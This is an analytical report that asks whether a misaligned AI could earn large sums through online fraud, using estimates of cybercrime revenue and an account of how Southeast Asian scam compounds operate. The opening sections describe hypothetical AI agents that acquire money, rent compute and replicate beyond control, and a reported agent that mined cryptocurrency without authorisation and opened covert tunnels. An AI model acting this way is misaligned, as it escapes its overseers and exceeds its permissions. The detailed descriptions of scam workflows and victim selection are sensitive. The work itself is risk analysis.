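# What criminal fraud shows about the money an AI could make by breaking the law

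## The argument from criminal income to AI wealth

Online fraud is taking money by deception over the internet or telephone. Fraudsters, often operating from another country, pose as lovers, suppliers, bank staff or investment advisers and persuade their victims to send payments. *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, from the AI policy institute GovAI, puts the yearly cost of all cybercrime, including spending on defence, at about $500 billion. Some writers on the risks of advanced AI treat this criminal economy as a guide to what a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, could earn. They reason that if such a system also ignored the law, the income of today's criminals would be available to it.

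*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) gives the usual reason for expecting an AI to seek money. Systems with very different final goals would find many of the same intermediate goals useful, and money helps with almost any aim. The most immediate use is buying computing power, since a system cut off from its developer would have to rent its own hardware. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) counts earning money as one component of autonomous replication, the ability of a system to copy itself onto new machines and keep running without human help. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting AI systems that have escaped control, describes a hypothetical agent that pays for computing from cryptocurrency accounts. The agent funds these accounts with bug bounties, the rewards that companies offer for reports of security flaws.

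There is little evidence of real systems doing anything like this. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) describes an agent that tried to mine cryptocurrency without authorisation while a team affiliated with Alibaba was training it. Marino and Juels, who cite the same case, add that the agent opened covert network tunnels and that no human had told it to mine. Diverting computing power in this way is still quite different from defrauding a person.

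Bug bounties are one of many legal sources of income open to a capable AI system. Rohlf (2024), in *AI Replication*, rejects AI doom scenarios but works through this one as a thought experiment. He expects freelance writing, programming and bounties to cover an agent's running costs, though probably not the training of new models. In his view, crime could pay for that too, because a single success brings in so much more. Crime also requires no employer, licence or legal identity, whereas an honest freelancer eventually has to prove their identity to a client or a bank. The threat of prison restrains some human criminals but would do little to deter software. Rohlf's comparison overstates the returns from crime, however, because it sets an average ransom payment, which he puts at about $5 million, against ordinary fees for ordinary jobs and leaves out the attacks that earned nothing.

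### The four premises

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

1. Criminals take very large sums through remote work, most of it done in text.
2. An AI system could do that work.
3. The system could keep the proceeds and spend them.
4. It could expand the business without meeting new limits.

The conclusion that an AI could grow rich by crime needs all four, and each rests on different evidence.

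The cryptocurrency investment scam is the best example of fraud that can be carried out remotely and through text. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which counts complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes the usual sequence. A scammer makes contact by text message, social media, advertisement or dating app and moves the conversation to a messaging platform. The victim sends cryptocurrency to a fake trading site, sees fake profits there and sends more. When the victim tries to withdraw money, they are told to pay taxes and fees. None of these steps requires meeting in person. Some other frauds do, and the FBI recorded about 725 complaints in which couriers collected cash or precious metals, with losses of $311.8 million, or roughly $430,000 per complaint.

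The argument that an AI could take over criminals' work goes back at least to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018). Attackers then faced a trade-off between scale and efficacy. A mass email takes almost no effort to send but rarely succeeds, while a message researched and written for one person succeeds more often but takes a human's time. Brundage and colleagues predicted that AI would ease this trade-off by doing the labour. In October 2024, Rohlf wrote that no existing model had the skill needed for crimes that require breaking into computers. That judgement is now out of date. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, reports that new models have raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000 per cent.

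An AI could use cryptocurrency to keep the money it made. A cryptocurrency address is derived from a cryptographic key and carries no name, and banks and governments generally cannot stop or reverse a transfer. Marino and Juels imagine an operator who tells an agent to increase its cryptocurrency holdings however it sees fit. The agent launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds and pays out funds automatically. Nobody can switch the contract off, and the victims may have no one to prosecute. Marino and Juels acknowledge that some control remains with the exchanges that turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money, firms that hold customers' keys, and issuers of stablecoins, which are tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar. They think an agent could often get around these controls, and note that launderers still use stablecoins even though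 issuers can freeze them. This suggests that some criminal money gets through, but not how much or at what price.

The argument that criminal income could make an AI dangerous assumes that the income can grow without limit. Holden Karnofsky makes the general case for such growth in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He considers an AI that can do whatever a human working remotely can do. By the estimates he uses, the computing power that trained it could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. The copies could then earn money and rent hardware to run more copies. Karnofsky has mostly lawful earnings in mind, such as trading in financial markets. For fraud to sustain the same growth, the supply of victims would have to grow as fast as the number of copies.

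### The schemes and the trades around them

Six kinds of crime supply most of the evidence.

- In a romance scam, the criminal feigns a relationship and asks for money.
- In a romance-baiting scam, also called pig butchering, the criminal builds trust over weeks and then steers the victim into a fake investment.
- In business email compromise (BEC), a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier and tricks an organisation into paying.
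- Ransomware is extortion by locking an organisation's data, threatening to publish it, or both.
- In a rug pull, the creators of a crypto token let others buy it and then withdraw the money behind it.
- In a technical support scam, a caller posing as a technician charges for a problem that does not exist or talks the victim into handing over access to an account.

Other people make a living from these schemes. Scam compounds are guarded sites where many workers, often trafficked, run online scams. Money mules lend their bank accounts to receive stolen money and pass it on. Guarantee marketplaces are online markets for criminal services. They hold deposits or payments so that strangers can trade. Launderers disguise where money came from and keep a share, called the laundering discount.

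### What counts as criminal income

The term "criminal income" is used for four different sums, which can differ greatly. Victim losses are what victims say they lost, or what someone estimates they lost. Gross revenue is the money that reaches criminals, before any costs, fees, freezes or seizures. Profit is gross revenue minus the cost of running the operation. Usable wealth is what remains after recalls, freezes, seizures, laundering fees and operating costs, and it is the only one of the four that an AI could spend on something like renting a server.

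Victims usually lose more than criminals gain. *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues, 2012) compares cybercriminals to a thief who earns a little cash by stripping copper wire from a railway signalling system and leaves a repair bill in the tens of thousands. The paper distinguishes between criminal revenue, direct losses (including the victim's time and trouble), indirect losses (such as reduced trust in online banking) and the cost of defence. Its most lopsided case is a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010. The botnet earned its owners about $2.7 million, while the world probably spent more than $1 billion on preventing spam. About $100 billion of GovAI's total is likewise defence spending, which criminals don't receive.

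Reported losses can also understate criminals' gross revenue. The FBI's total for ransomware losses in 2025 was only $32 million, partly because it left out victims who gave no amount or who reported to a field office.

Criminals' usable wealth is smaller than their gross revenue because banks and the police stop some of the money. In 2025 the FBI tried to freeze stolen transfers in 3,900 incidents and froze $679 million of $1.16 billion, or 58 per cent. These were cases it learned of soon enough for a freeze to be worth trying, and the amount frozen was about 3 per cent of the $20.9 billion in losses that victims reported that year. So the share a criminal loses this way depends heavily on the scheme and on how soon the victim notices.

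An industry's total is also a poor guide to what any single organisation earns. The FBI puts American losses to call-centre fraud in 2025 at over $2.9 billion. That December, Indian investigators working with the FBI broke up a large network in Noida, near Delhi, to which victims attributed $48.7 million in losses. That is less than 2 per cent of the yearly total, even if all the losses occurred in 2025. An AI that matched a large, successful gang would therefore earn a small share of the industry's total. To earn on the scale of the whole industry, it would have to displace most of the other gangs or find victims they had missed, which again assumes the growth premise.

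### A formula for usable income

The quantities combine into one expression for what an operation can spend from a given period's work:

usable income = people reached × share who pay × average payment × (1 − share recalled, frozen or seized) × (1 − laundering fee) − operating costs

In an invented example, an operation reaches 100,000 people, and 0.1 per cent of them, or 100 victims, pay $5,000 each, for gross revenue of $500,000. Banks and police recover 20 per cent, leaving $400,000. Launderers keep a quarter of that, leaving $300,000. Wages, accounts and equipment cost $180,000, so usable income is $120,000. Profit calculated before recovery and laundering would be $320,000. The victims lost at least $500,000.

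If automation halves the operating costs, usable income rises by 75 per cent, to $210,000, with no additional victims. If costs instead stay the same and banks learn to recover 60 per cent of the money, the operation keeps $150,000 after laundering against costs of $180,000, so it loses money on the same number of victims. Automation lowers only the operating costs, and a defence that reduces how much money the operation keeps can cancel the saving.

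When an operation grows, its marginal returns can fall below its average returns. Suppose the same invented operation contacts another 900,000 people, and only 20 of them pay because it approached the likeliest victims first. Gross revenue rises by $100,000. The average across all million contacts is 60 cents, but each additional contact brought in about 11 cents. After recoveries and laundering, the expansion yields $60,000, so it loses money if it cost more than that to carry out. Multiplying average income by the number of copies an AI could run assumes that additional contacts bring in as much as earlier ones.

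Herley and Florêncio (2008), in *A Profitless Endeavor*, applied this reasoning to a whole criminal trade, phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving up their passwords. Their model comes from the economics of fisheries. Let X be the pool of money that phishing can reach and E the total effort of all phishers. Left alone, the pool grows at a rate f(X). Phishers harvest an amount H, and each stolen dollar removes m dollars from the pool, where m is at least 1 because a victim who has lost money guards the rest more closely. The pool therefore changes at the rate

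dX/dt = f(X) − m·H

and holds steady when H = f(X)/m. More effort means a smaller pool. The harvest that phishers can sustain thus rises with effort at first, reaches a peak and then falls.

A single owner of the pool would stop adding effort at or before the peak. Because nobody owns it, newcomers keep arriving as long as the average return, H/E, exceeds the cost of a unit of effort, which for most phishers is the wage they could earn elsewhere. Entry stops when the two are equal. Total revenue then just covers total costs, and the average phisher earns no more than in the next best job. If automation lowers the cost of effort, whoever has it first profits. Others then follow, adding effort until the average return falls to the new cost, and if the trade was already past its peak, this shrinks total revenue.

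According to this model, an AI that automated fraud before anyone else could make good money for a while, but its income would fall as others copied it. It is uncertain how far the model applies beyond phishing. Losses reported to the FBI have risen every year since 2020, which is hard to reconcile with a shrinking pool of money to steal unless victims have become more likely to report. Newer schemes may have enlarged the pool by reaching retirement savings that password theft did not reach. Software also gives up no wages by committing fraud, so it would continue at returns low enough to make human criminals quit.

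Each term of the formula has some branch of criminal business that puts it to the test.

| Term | Where the evidence lies | Premise at stake |
|---|---|---|
| People reached | Romance scams run with language models; measurements of AI's effect on fraud since 2023 | An AI could do the work |
| Share who pay | Romance scams, ransomware victims who refuse, buyers of fraudulent crypto tokens | Growth without new limits |
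| Average payment | Business email compromise, ransomware | Very large sums from remote work |
| Share recalled, frozen or seized | Business email compromise; rules that make banks and platforms pay | Keeping the proceeds |
| Laundering fee | Guarantee marketplaces, laundering networks | Keeping and spending the proceeds |
| Operating costs | Scam compounds, the protection they buy, and their moves after crackdowns | An AI could do the work, and more cheaply |

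## How much fraud takes in, and how far the estimates can be trusted

Published estimates of the yearly cost of cybercrime run from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions, partly because they count different things. The FBI adds up the losses reported in complaints, survey researchers ask a sample of people what they lost, and blockchain analysts follow payments to addresses they have linked to criminals. Several of the largest totals also include spending on repairs and security.

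### Complaints to the FBI

In 2025 the FBI received 1,008,597 complaints reporting losses of $20.877 billion, 26 per cent more than in 2024. The bureau classes $17.7 billion of this as cyber-enabled fraud, which includes investment fraud ($8.6 billion), business email compromise, technical support scams, extortion and similar schemes. The $17.7 billion is a better guide to what criminals received than the total, which also includes $435 million for data breaches. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti point out in *Global Cybercrime Damages* (2026) that a breach at a company involves no obvious payment to anyone.

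Losses are concentrated in a small share of complaints. Investment fraud produced 7 per cent of complaints and 41 per cent of losses, or about $118,000 per complaint. Phishing produced 19 per cent of complaints and 1 per cent of losses, or about $1,100 per complaint. Few people who complained lost an amount close to the overall average of $20,699, because most lost nothing. In 2024, about 256,000 of nearly 860,000 complaints involved a loss, and those losses averaged roughly $65,000.

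FBI analysts review complaints, adjust the losses where they see reason to, and remove duplicates as far as they can. The figures still depend on what victims report, usually soon after the fraud. Some victims later get money back. If the bank recalls the payment, the criminal loses the money, but if the bank refunds the victim from its own funds, the criminal keeps it. The FBI's loss total does not separate these two cases.

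Reported losses have grown fivefold since 2020, when they were $4.2 billion. Complaints rose by only 27 per cent over the same period, so the average loss per complaint has almost quadrupled. A greater general willingness to report can't explain that, although people with large losses may have become more likely to report them. According to AARP, an American organisation for older people, losses among complainants aged 60 and over rose by about 60 per cent in 2025, to $7.7 billion. That group accounts for roughly two-thirds of the year's increase, which is consistent with newer schemes reaching retirement savings.

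### GovAI's estimate for the world

*Global Cybercrime Damages* is the full report behind GovAI's figure of about $500 billion a year. Lukosiute and colleagues reviewed 27 estimates, 20 of which are their own rough calculations from other people's data. They reject the highest, $22.5 trillion from a 2018 study by the American research organisation RAND, as a measure of actual losses because it would equal about 22 per cent of the world's economic output. Two of RAND's three models leave out the probability of an attack, and one of these treats every asset as exposed, which RAND acknowledges includes even a cornfield.

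Their own estimate adds three components:

- about $200 billion in direct losses to individuals
- about $200 billion in direct losses and response costs to businesses and other organisations
- about $100 billion in additional spending on defence

They give a 90 per cent confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion for the total.

The defence component is the simplest. Three market research firms estimated that the world spent between $155 billion and $244 billion on cybersecurity in 2024. Lukosiute and colleagues took $200 billion as a midpoint and assumed that half of it pays for prevention and half for cleaning up after incidents.

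For the business component they used a British government survey of 2,180 businesses. In the survey, 43 per cent of businesses reported a breach or attack in the past year, 16 per cent of those suffered some harm, and the worst incident cost the harmed businesses £8,260 on average. That comes to about $726 for every business in the country, harmed or not. The rest is scaling:

$726 × 3 × 1.4 million businesses × 1.8 × 32 ≈ $175 billion

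Multiplying by 1.8 extends the figure from private firms to the whole British economy, and multiplying by 32 extends it from Britain to the world. The factor of 3 is a judgement about how many times more a year's incidents cost than the worst one alone. Businesses that suffered breaches had about 20 a year on average, so this factor could in principle lie anywhere from 1 to 20. Lukosiute and colleagues prefer a low number because the worst incident probably accounts for much of the damage, and they round the result up to $200 billion. With a factor of 1 the component would fall to about $60 billion, and with a factor of 20 it would exceed $1.1 trillion.

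They attribute about $125 billion of the business component to remediation, such as consultants, new equipment and legal fees. That leaves $75 billion in direct costs. Even this may overstate what criminals received, because the British survey's direct costs overlap with clean-up spending.

The component for individuals starts from a survey of about 10,000 American adults in 2020 by Breen, Herley and Redmiles. It asked about six crimes: non-delivery of goods, non-payment, extortion, overpayment scams, advance-fee fraud, and bank or card fraud. Multiplying the share of people affected by the average loss for each crime gives $49 per adult per year. The calculation then runs:

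$49 × 1.25 ÷ 0.30 × 267 million adults × 3.8 ≈ $207 billion

Here 1.25 adjusts for inflation, 3.8 is the ratio of the world's economy to America's, and 0.30 is the six crimes' share of all cybercrime against individuals. That share is the weak point, because the report lists it as 14 per cent for 2024 but uses the 2019 value of 30 per cent in the formula. Using 14 per cent instead gives about $444 billion.

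The survey also did not cover investment fraud, now the crime with the largest losses in the FBI's figures. About $38 of the $49 comes from bank and card fraud. The estimate is therefore based mainly on losses from one kind of theft, and relies on the assumption that losses from the crimes left out are proportionate.

Of the $500 billion, $100 billion went on defence and $125 billion on remediation, neither of which is criminal income. Criminals could have received at most about $275 billion.

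### Losses in East Asia and the Pacific

The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) published a much larger regional figure in July 2026. It estimated that scams cost victims in East and Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand between $88.3 billion and $114.1 billion in 2025 (Koroleva, 2026, *UN Report Details Southeast Asia's Interconnected Criminal Economy*). The figure counts victims who live in the region, wherever the scammers are. It hardly overlaps with the FBI's total, which is where an American defrauded from a compound in Cambodia would be counted.

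According to Tabla's *Online Scam Losses in Asia-Pacific Region up to $147 billion in 2025* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars, UNODC compared the new range with $18 billion to $38 billion in 2023 and found that losses had at least tripled. The top of the range did triple, but the ranges alone do not establish that losses at least tripled, because the bottom of the new range is only 2.3 times the top of the old one.

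The two figures may not cover the same countries either. UNODC (2024), which first published the 2023 estimate of $18 billion to $37 billion, described the victims as living in East and Southeast Asia and did not mention Australia or New Zealand. Adding those two fairly small economies could explain only a little of the difference, especially as China, South Korea and Taiwan reported the largest losses.

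A change of method could account for more of the rise. Neither Koroleva nor Tabla explains how UNODC reached the new figure. Lukosiute and colleagues group the agency's 2024 work with estimates that build on losses reported to authorities. If the 2025 figure also allows for unreported losses, or includes countries that had not supplied data before, some of the rise comes from the change in measurement. Losses reported to the FBI rose by 67 per cent between 2023 and 2025, which makes a real increase in Asia likely but does not support a tripling.

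Another way to estimate the industry's size is to multiply the number of criminals by what each brings in. UNODC did this in 2024 for ten Southeast Asian countries and got $27.4 billion to $36.5 billion a year, but did not publish the numbers behind its estimate. Lukosiute and colleagues made two estimates this way. For the first, they multiplied 370,000 scam workers worldwide by a quota of $25,000 a month, based on accounts from people who had left the compounds, and got $111 billion a year. Quotas are probably higher than real earnings, since bosses use them as a threat. For the second, they assumed that a worker's ransom or sale price roughly equals what the worker earns the boss in a year, and got at most $35 billion. They suspect the true figure is between the two, and call the exercise very incomplete.

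### Why blockchain firms disagree

The companies Chainalysis and TRM Labs trace cryptocurrency payments for police forces, banks and exchanges. Chainalysis found that scams received at least $14 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025 and thought the total might reach $17 billion. TRM Labs estimated the total at $35 billion for the same year.

Both firms can read every payment on a public blockchain, but their analysts have to link each anonymous address to a scam using victims' reports, information from the police, or payment patterns that suggest one owner controls a group of addresses. Each firm then adds up what the linked addresses received. The firms can reach different totals from the same blockchain because each keeps its own list of addresses, and they may also disagree about which schemes count as scams and how much evidence is enough to label an address. Gangs also move money between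 their own addresses, and unless analysts remove those transfers, they count the same money twice.

The totals for past years rise as analysts identify more of the addresses that received payments from fraud. A victim may take months to realise what has happened, and investigators may take years to find a gang's other addresses. The old payments are still on the blockchain, so when analysts link another address to fraud, they can add everything it received to the totals for the years in question. Chainalysis allows for an increase of about a fifth, from $14 billion to $17 billion.

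Later revisions make growth rates easy to misread. Suppose a firm first reports that scams took in $10 billion in one year, then revises the figure to $12 billion. Its first count for the next year is also $12 billion. Scam takings grew by 20 per cent compared with the original count, but not at all compared with the revised one. Comparing the two first counts is fairer, because the firm had the same amount of time to compile each.

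The FBI's data suggests that Chainalysis's minimum of $14 billion is too low. Complainants to the FBI, most of them American, reported losing $7.2 billion to cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025. If the world total were $14 billion, this one kind of scam, mostly in one country and counting only reported losses, would make up about half of it. TRM's $35 billion is easier to reconcile with the Asian losses that UNODC describes, though that does not show that TRM labels addresses more accurately. Neither total includes victims who paid by bank transfer, card or cash. Lukosiute and colleagues looked at Chainalysis's data and at Griffin and Mei's tracing of romance-baiting payments, but did not base their world total on blockchain evidence because nobody knows what share of cybercrime payments goes through cryptocurrency.

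### How one answer becomes $10 billion

Surveys avoid the need for a victim to file a complaint, but they have a serious weakness of their own. Florêncio and Herley, in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, illustrate it with a survey of 1,000 people that stands for a population of 200 million. Each respondent represents 200,000 people. If one of them claims to have lost $50,000, that answer adds

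$50,000 × 200,000 = $10 billion

to the national estimate. Five such answers produce an estimate of $50 billion.

Errors in reported losses do not cancel out. A respondent who forgets a $500 loss lowers the total by $500, but one who exaggerates can raise it by any amount. In 2006 the US Federal Trade Commission surveyed about 5,000 people on identity theft and discarded two answers, one of which claimed a loss of $999,999 from stolen intellectual property. Keeping them would have added $37.3 billion to its national estimate, making it more than three times the published $15.6 billion. The commission's estimates for 2004 and 2008 were $47 billion and $54 billion, so either identity theft fell sharply and soon recovered, or the estimates were mostly noise.

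Survey estimates are least reliable for crimes that are rare and whose losses are very uneven. Florêncio and Herley give the example of a crime that affects 2 per cent of people. A survey of 1,000 people would find about 20 victims, and if their losses were spread as unevenly as American wealth, one victim would account for about half of the estimate. Reported cybercrime losses were even more uneven. In an earlier set of FBI complaints, the average loss was $5,580 and the median was $575, which implies that 1 per cent of victims bore about 78 per cent of the losses.

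A survey's results also depend on who chooses to answer. If victims are five times as likely as other people to respond, the survey will overstate the share of victims about fivefold. If 1 per cent of people are victims and another 1 per cent invent answers, up to half of the reported cases may be fictional. Florêncio and Herley conclude that "no faith whatever" can be placed in the cybercrime surveys of their time.

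That goes somewhat too far, because small surveys can also miss real losses. If one person in 10,000 loses $500,000 to a crime, the true average loss is $50 per person. A survey of 1,000 people has about a 90 per cent chance of including no victims, which would give an estimated loss of zero. If it includes one, the estimate is $500 per person, ten times too high. Lukosiute and colleagues see a similar danger in the British business data, where fewer than 80 large companies gave cost figures and one very large employer could change the average.

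The survey behind GovAI's figure for individuals is better than the ones that Florêncio and Herley criticised. Herley helped to write it, it reached about 10,000 people, and it described each crime in plain language. But its average still depends heavily on a few people's answers. About 108 respondents (1.1 per cent) reported losing money to bank or card fraud, and their answers supply more than three-quarters of the $49 average loss. If all respondents carry equal weight, each dollar reported adds about $423,000 to the world estimate. A single mistaken claim of $50,000 would therefore add $21 billion, about a tenth of the figure for individuals.

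### How much goes unreported

Complaint totals, by contrast, are too low, because most victims don't file a complaint. According to a head of the FBI's complaint centre, only 10 to 12 per cent of American victims did so in 2016. Lukosiute and colleagues cite a similar rate, about 14 per cent, from Britain's National Crime Agency, and 10 to 18 per cent for businesses. To show what such rates imply, they multiplied the $16.6 billion reported to the FBI in 2024 by 10 for unreported crime and by 3.8 for the rest of the world, and got about $630 billion. If victims reported 90 per cent of cases, the result would be $70 billion.

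The higher figure assumes that people who stay silent lose as much on average as people who complain. But the share of victims who complain can be very different from the share of the money they report. Suppose 900 people lose $200 each and 100 people lose $20,000 each, for a total of $2.18 million. If 5 per cent of the first group and 60 per cent of the second complain, the police hear from 105 people, or 10.5 per cent of victims, but learn of $1.21 million, more than half of the money. Dividing the reported sum by the share of victims who complained would give an estimate of $11.5 million, over five times the true loss.

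Reporting rates seem to vary this much between real crimes. The survey by Breen and colleagues implies that bank and card fraud cost American adults about $10 billion in 2020. Complaints to the FBI in 2025 reported $283 million in losses to credit card and cheque fraud, less than 3 per cent of that. The years and definitions differ, but not by enough to explain the gap. Someone who finds a false charge on a card calls the bank, which will often refund it, so they have little reason to report it to the FBI.

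People who send their savings to a fake trading site usually can't get a refund, which gives them more reason to report the loss. Some still stay silent out of shame, so Americans' true losses to investment fraud are probably well above the $8.6 billion a year reported. Ten times that would be $86 billion, close to UNODC's lower estimate for all scams in a region with several times as many people. A factor of two or three is more plausible, though nobody has measured it.

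### A range for criminal revenue

With defence and remediation removed, the main estimates compare as follows.

| Estimate | What it counts | Amount per year | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints to the FBI, 2025 | Reported losses to cyber-enabled fraud, mostly American | $17.7 billion | Most victims do not complain |
| Payments on blockchains, 2025 | Cryptocurrency sent to addresses linked to scams | $14 billion to $35 billion | Misses unidentified addresses and all other forms of payment |
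| Scam workers | Estimated workforce multiplied by takings per worker | $35 billion to $111 billion | Takings per worker are largely a guess |
| East and Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand, 2025 | Estimated losses of victims living there | $88.3 billion to $114.1 billion | No explanation of the method in press accounts |
| Surveys scaled to the world | Direct losses of individuals and organisations | Up to $275 billion | A few respondents supply most of the total |

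These amounts cannot simply be added, because the same payment may appear in several rows. They support an estimate of about $70 billion to $275 billion a year in gross revenue from online fraud and related theft.

The lower end is the $17.7 billion reported to the FBI, multiplied by 3.8 to cover the world, with no allowance for unreported crime. It could be too high only if other countries lose much less than the United States relative to their economies. UNODC's estimate suggests it is too low. If that estimate is roughly right, victims in the United States and the Asia-Pacific region alone lost more than $100 billion in 2025. The upper end is GovAI's total without defence and remediation. It depends heavily on roughly 108 answers about bank and card fraud, and on treating all direct costs to businesses as payments to criminals.

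Even $70 billion a year is a very large sum, so the premise that criminals earn a great deal from remote work holds despite the uncertainty. However, the range is too wide to show whether the total has recently grown by a fifth. Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that an increase of that size caused by AI would not be directly detectable in the data, even though it would add about $100 billion a year to their estimate of the total cost. The upper end is also weaker evidence about scams that depend on persuasion than it seems, because more than three-quarters of the surveyed losses behind its largest component came from bank and card fraud, which can take money from an account without any conversation with its owner.

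## Scam compounds in Southeast Asia: how the business works

Much of the world's romance-baiting happens in scam compounds in Southeast Asia. A compound's managers rent space to several scam companies at once, provide desks, beds and food, and arrange protection with the local authorities. Each company has divisions that run particular scams. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) identified more than 500 suspected sites in Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines.

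The sites vary greatly in size. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) interviewed 19 survivors for *A Wicked Problem* (2026), and some described walled towns of over 500 acres with their own supermarkets and casinos. Other scam companies work from a single apartment or a few hotel rooms.

### Who does what

Gressel and colleagues give the most detailed account of how the companies divide their work. They interviewed 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 115 had done low-level scam work, and most of them were trafficking survivors. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, smugglers, money launderers and AI specialists. Aid organisations and survivor networks helped the researchers find people who were safe and well enough to talk. To protect the interviewees, the team took notes instead of recording. Two researchers independently sorted a shared set of interviews by theme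 and largely agreed (Cohen's kappa was 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

The sample is not random, and few current bosses would agree to be interviewed. The interviews are therefore better evidence of how the work is organised than of how common each arrangement is.

Gressel and colleagues divide a romance-baiting scam into three stages.

- **Hook.** Workers send out large numbers of "wrong number" texts and dating-app messages. They ask those who reply about their job, family and investments, and move the promising ones to an encrypted app.
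- **Line.** Over weeks or months, a worker chats with the target every day, posing as someone attractive and rich, and gradually brings up investing.
- **Sinker.** A senior operator takes over, persuades the target to pay into a fake trading platform and presses for larger and larger deposits.

The first two stages need little talent because the company gives workers scripts, training and a character to play. One survivor from Myawaddy, on Myanmar's border with Thailand, played a successful woman in her thirties who worked in the beauty industry. The company chose that industry because most men would not ask much about it.

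In one Myanmar division of about 300 people, about 260 (87 per cent) worked on the first two stages. The other 40 or so handled extraction, management, laundering and technology. The researchers based these figures on floor plans sketched by survivors and staffing data confirmed by human resources employees. The ratio may differ in other divisions, but the handover to senior staff seems to be common, since 127 of the 145 insiders described systematic handovers.

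The 87 per cent figure is the best evidence that software could do most of the work in a compound, because the first two stages consist almost entirely of scripted text. But it is a share of jobs, so it is weak evidence of how much of the income depends on each stage. The companies give extraction to their most skilled people, because a mistake at that stage wastes weeks of work.

### Why workers drop most targets early

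Building trust takes a lot of labour, so the companies try to do it only with people who are likely to pay a lot. Workers look for signs that a person has money, such as a well-paid job, and signs that they are open to manipulation, such as loneliness or quick replies. They drop people who have little money, answer rarely or keep raising doubts.

Suppose, for illustration, that a month of conversation with one target costs the company $50 of a worker's time. A target with a 1 per cent chance of paying $2,000 is worth $20 on average, so the company loses money by continuing. A target with the same chance of paying $50,000 is worth $500. If software cut the cost of the conversation to $5, the first target would become worth pursuing too, but would add only $15 in profit. Cheaper labour lets a company keep more of the targets it now drops, but those targets bring in the least money.

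### Recruitment and coercion

Recruiters offer what look like ordinary jobs through social media, local agents and recruits' own friends. *The Business of Exploitation* (Amerhauser and Thill, 2025) describes one man in Myawaddy who paid a recruiter about $300 for what he thought was casino work. Another survivor's family mortgaged their farm and pond and took out a loan to pay a $3,000 fee, according to OHCHR. Fifteen of the 19 survivors OHCHR surveyed had not known that scam compounds existed.

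The companies also recruit speakers of particular languages. NDTV's *Cybercrime Gangs Extorted Over $88 Billion In Scams From Asia-Pacific*, which reports UNODC's July 2026 findings, lists advertisements for speakers of German, Polish, Swedish, Norwegian and other languages.

When recruits arrive, operators usually lock them in and take their passports. Many recruits see a contract only after this. One Bangladeshi man had to sign an 18-month contract that required him to make $200,000 for the company. Some survivors worked up to 19 hours a day. Operators beat and tortured people who missed their targets, and every survivor OHCHR interviewed had suffered or witnessed treatment that the office considers torture.

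Debt also keeps people in the compounds. Operators charge workers for food, lodging, medicine and missed quotas, and one insider told Gressel and colleagues of a bill for "breathing seaside air". Amerhauser and Thill describe a man who worked 70 hours a week and whose entire $600 monthly salary went to repaying his employer. Operators of some compounds in Myanmar demand between $1,500 and $22,000 from anyone who wants to leave, and families have paid ransoms of up to $100,000.

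Some workers know they are joining a scam, and some earn commission on what they steal. But many who expected to commit fraud did not expect to face violence or be locked in, so it is hard to count willing and forced workers separately.

### What the operators pay for

Amerhauser and Thill, who write for the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, a research organisation, collected many of the known prices. Gressel and colleagues report the prices of fake trading sites and identity documents.

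| Expense | Reported price |
|---|---|
| Wages, where a company pays any | $300 to $700 a month |
| Buying a worker from another compound in Cambodia | $1,000 to $15,000 |
| Buying a worker in Myanmar | Up to $10,000 |
| Satellite internet on a business plan | $140 to $500 a month |
| Copy of a fake trading site | A little over $200 |
| Identity documents for a social media profile | $70 to $100 |
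| Bribe to local police in O'Smach, Cambodia | $30,000 a month |
| Armed group's tax in Shwe Kokko, Myanmar, in 2024 | About $248 per worker |

The bribe figure comes from one Vietnamese survivor, and the other prices also come from scattered cases. Together they suggest that scamming tools cost far less than people and protection.

Premises are a larger expense. Many companies rent rooms, floors or whole buildings, often from local businesspeople with political connections. The United States Institute of Peace's *Transnational Crime in Southeast Asia* (2024) reports that gangs in Cambodia took over casinos and hotels that had lost their customers during the Covid-19 pandemic. The companies need electricity and water, and they hire cooks and cleaners from nearby towns, probably for a few hundred dollars a month each. Guards may come from the landlord, a private security firm, the police,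 an armed group or the scam company itself. Amerhauser and Thill think security and political protection are a significant cost but found little information on the payments.

A company also pays recruiters for each person they deliver, and pays launderers to make the stolen money spendable. It recovers part of its labour costs by overcharging workers, reselling them and collecting ransoms.

### What "$40 billion in profits" can mean

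UNODC estimated that hundreds of scam centres together make just under $40 billion in annual profits, according to a press release reproduced in Scoop's *Cyberfraud in the Mekong reaches inflection point, UNODC reveals* (2025). The release gives no method or costs, so readers cannot tell from it what UNODC counted as profit.

The "profit" from scam compounds could mean the scam companies' gross revenue, their net profit, or the combined gains of everyone who lives off the industry, including landlords and corrupt officials. A $30,000 bribe to a police officer lowers the company's net profit by $30,000 but leaves the combined gains unchanged, because the officer now has the money.

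UNODC's figure of $40 billion in "profits" is most likely gross revenue, since OHCHR has used the word that way. USIP estimated that the syndicates stole about $64 billion worldwide in 2023. OHCHR calls this amount "profits", while UN Geneva's *UN report exposes torture, rape in Southeast Asia’s multi-billion-dollar scam centres* (2026), a summary of OHCHR's findings, calls it "revenues". If UNODC did subtract costs, the centres' revenue must be well above $40 billion.

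### Revenue per worker

Dividing a year's takings by the workforce gives a rough idea of what each worker brings in. Griffin and Mei, in *How Do Crypto Flows Finance Slavery?*, traced about $27.8 billion a year in cryptocurrency into suspicious exchange accounts between 2021 and 2023. With a workforce of 220,000, that comes to

$27.8 billion ÷ 220,000 ≈ $126,000 per worker per year

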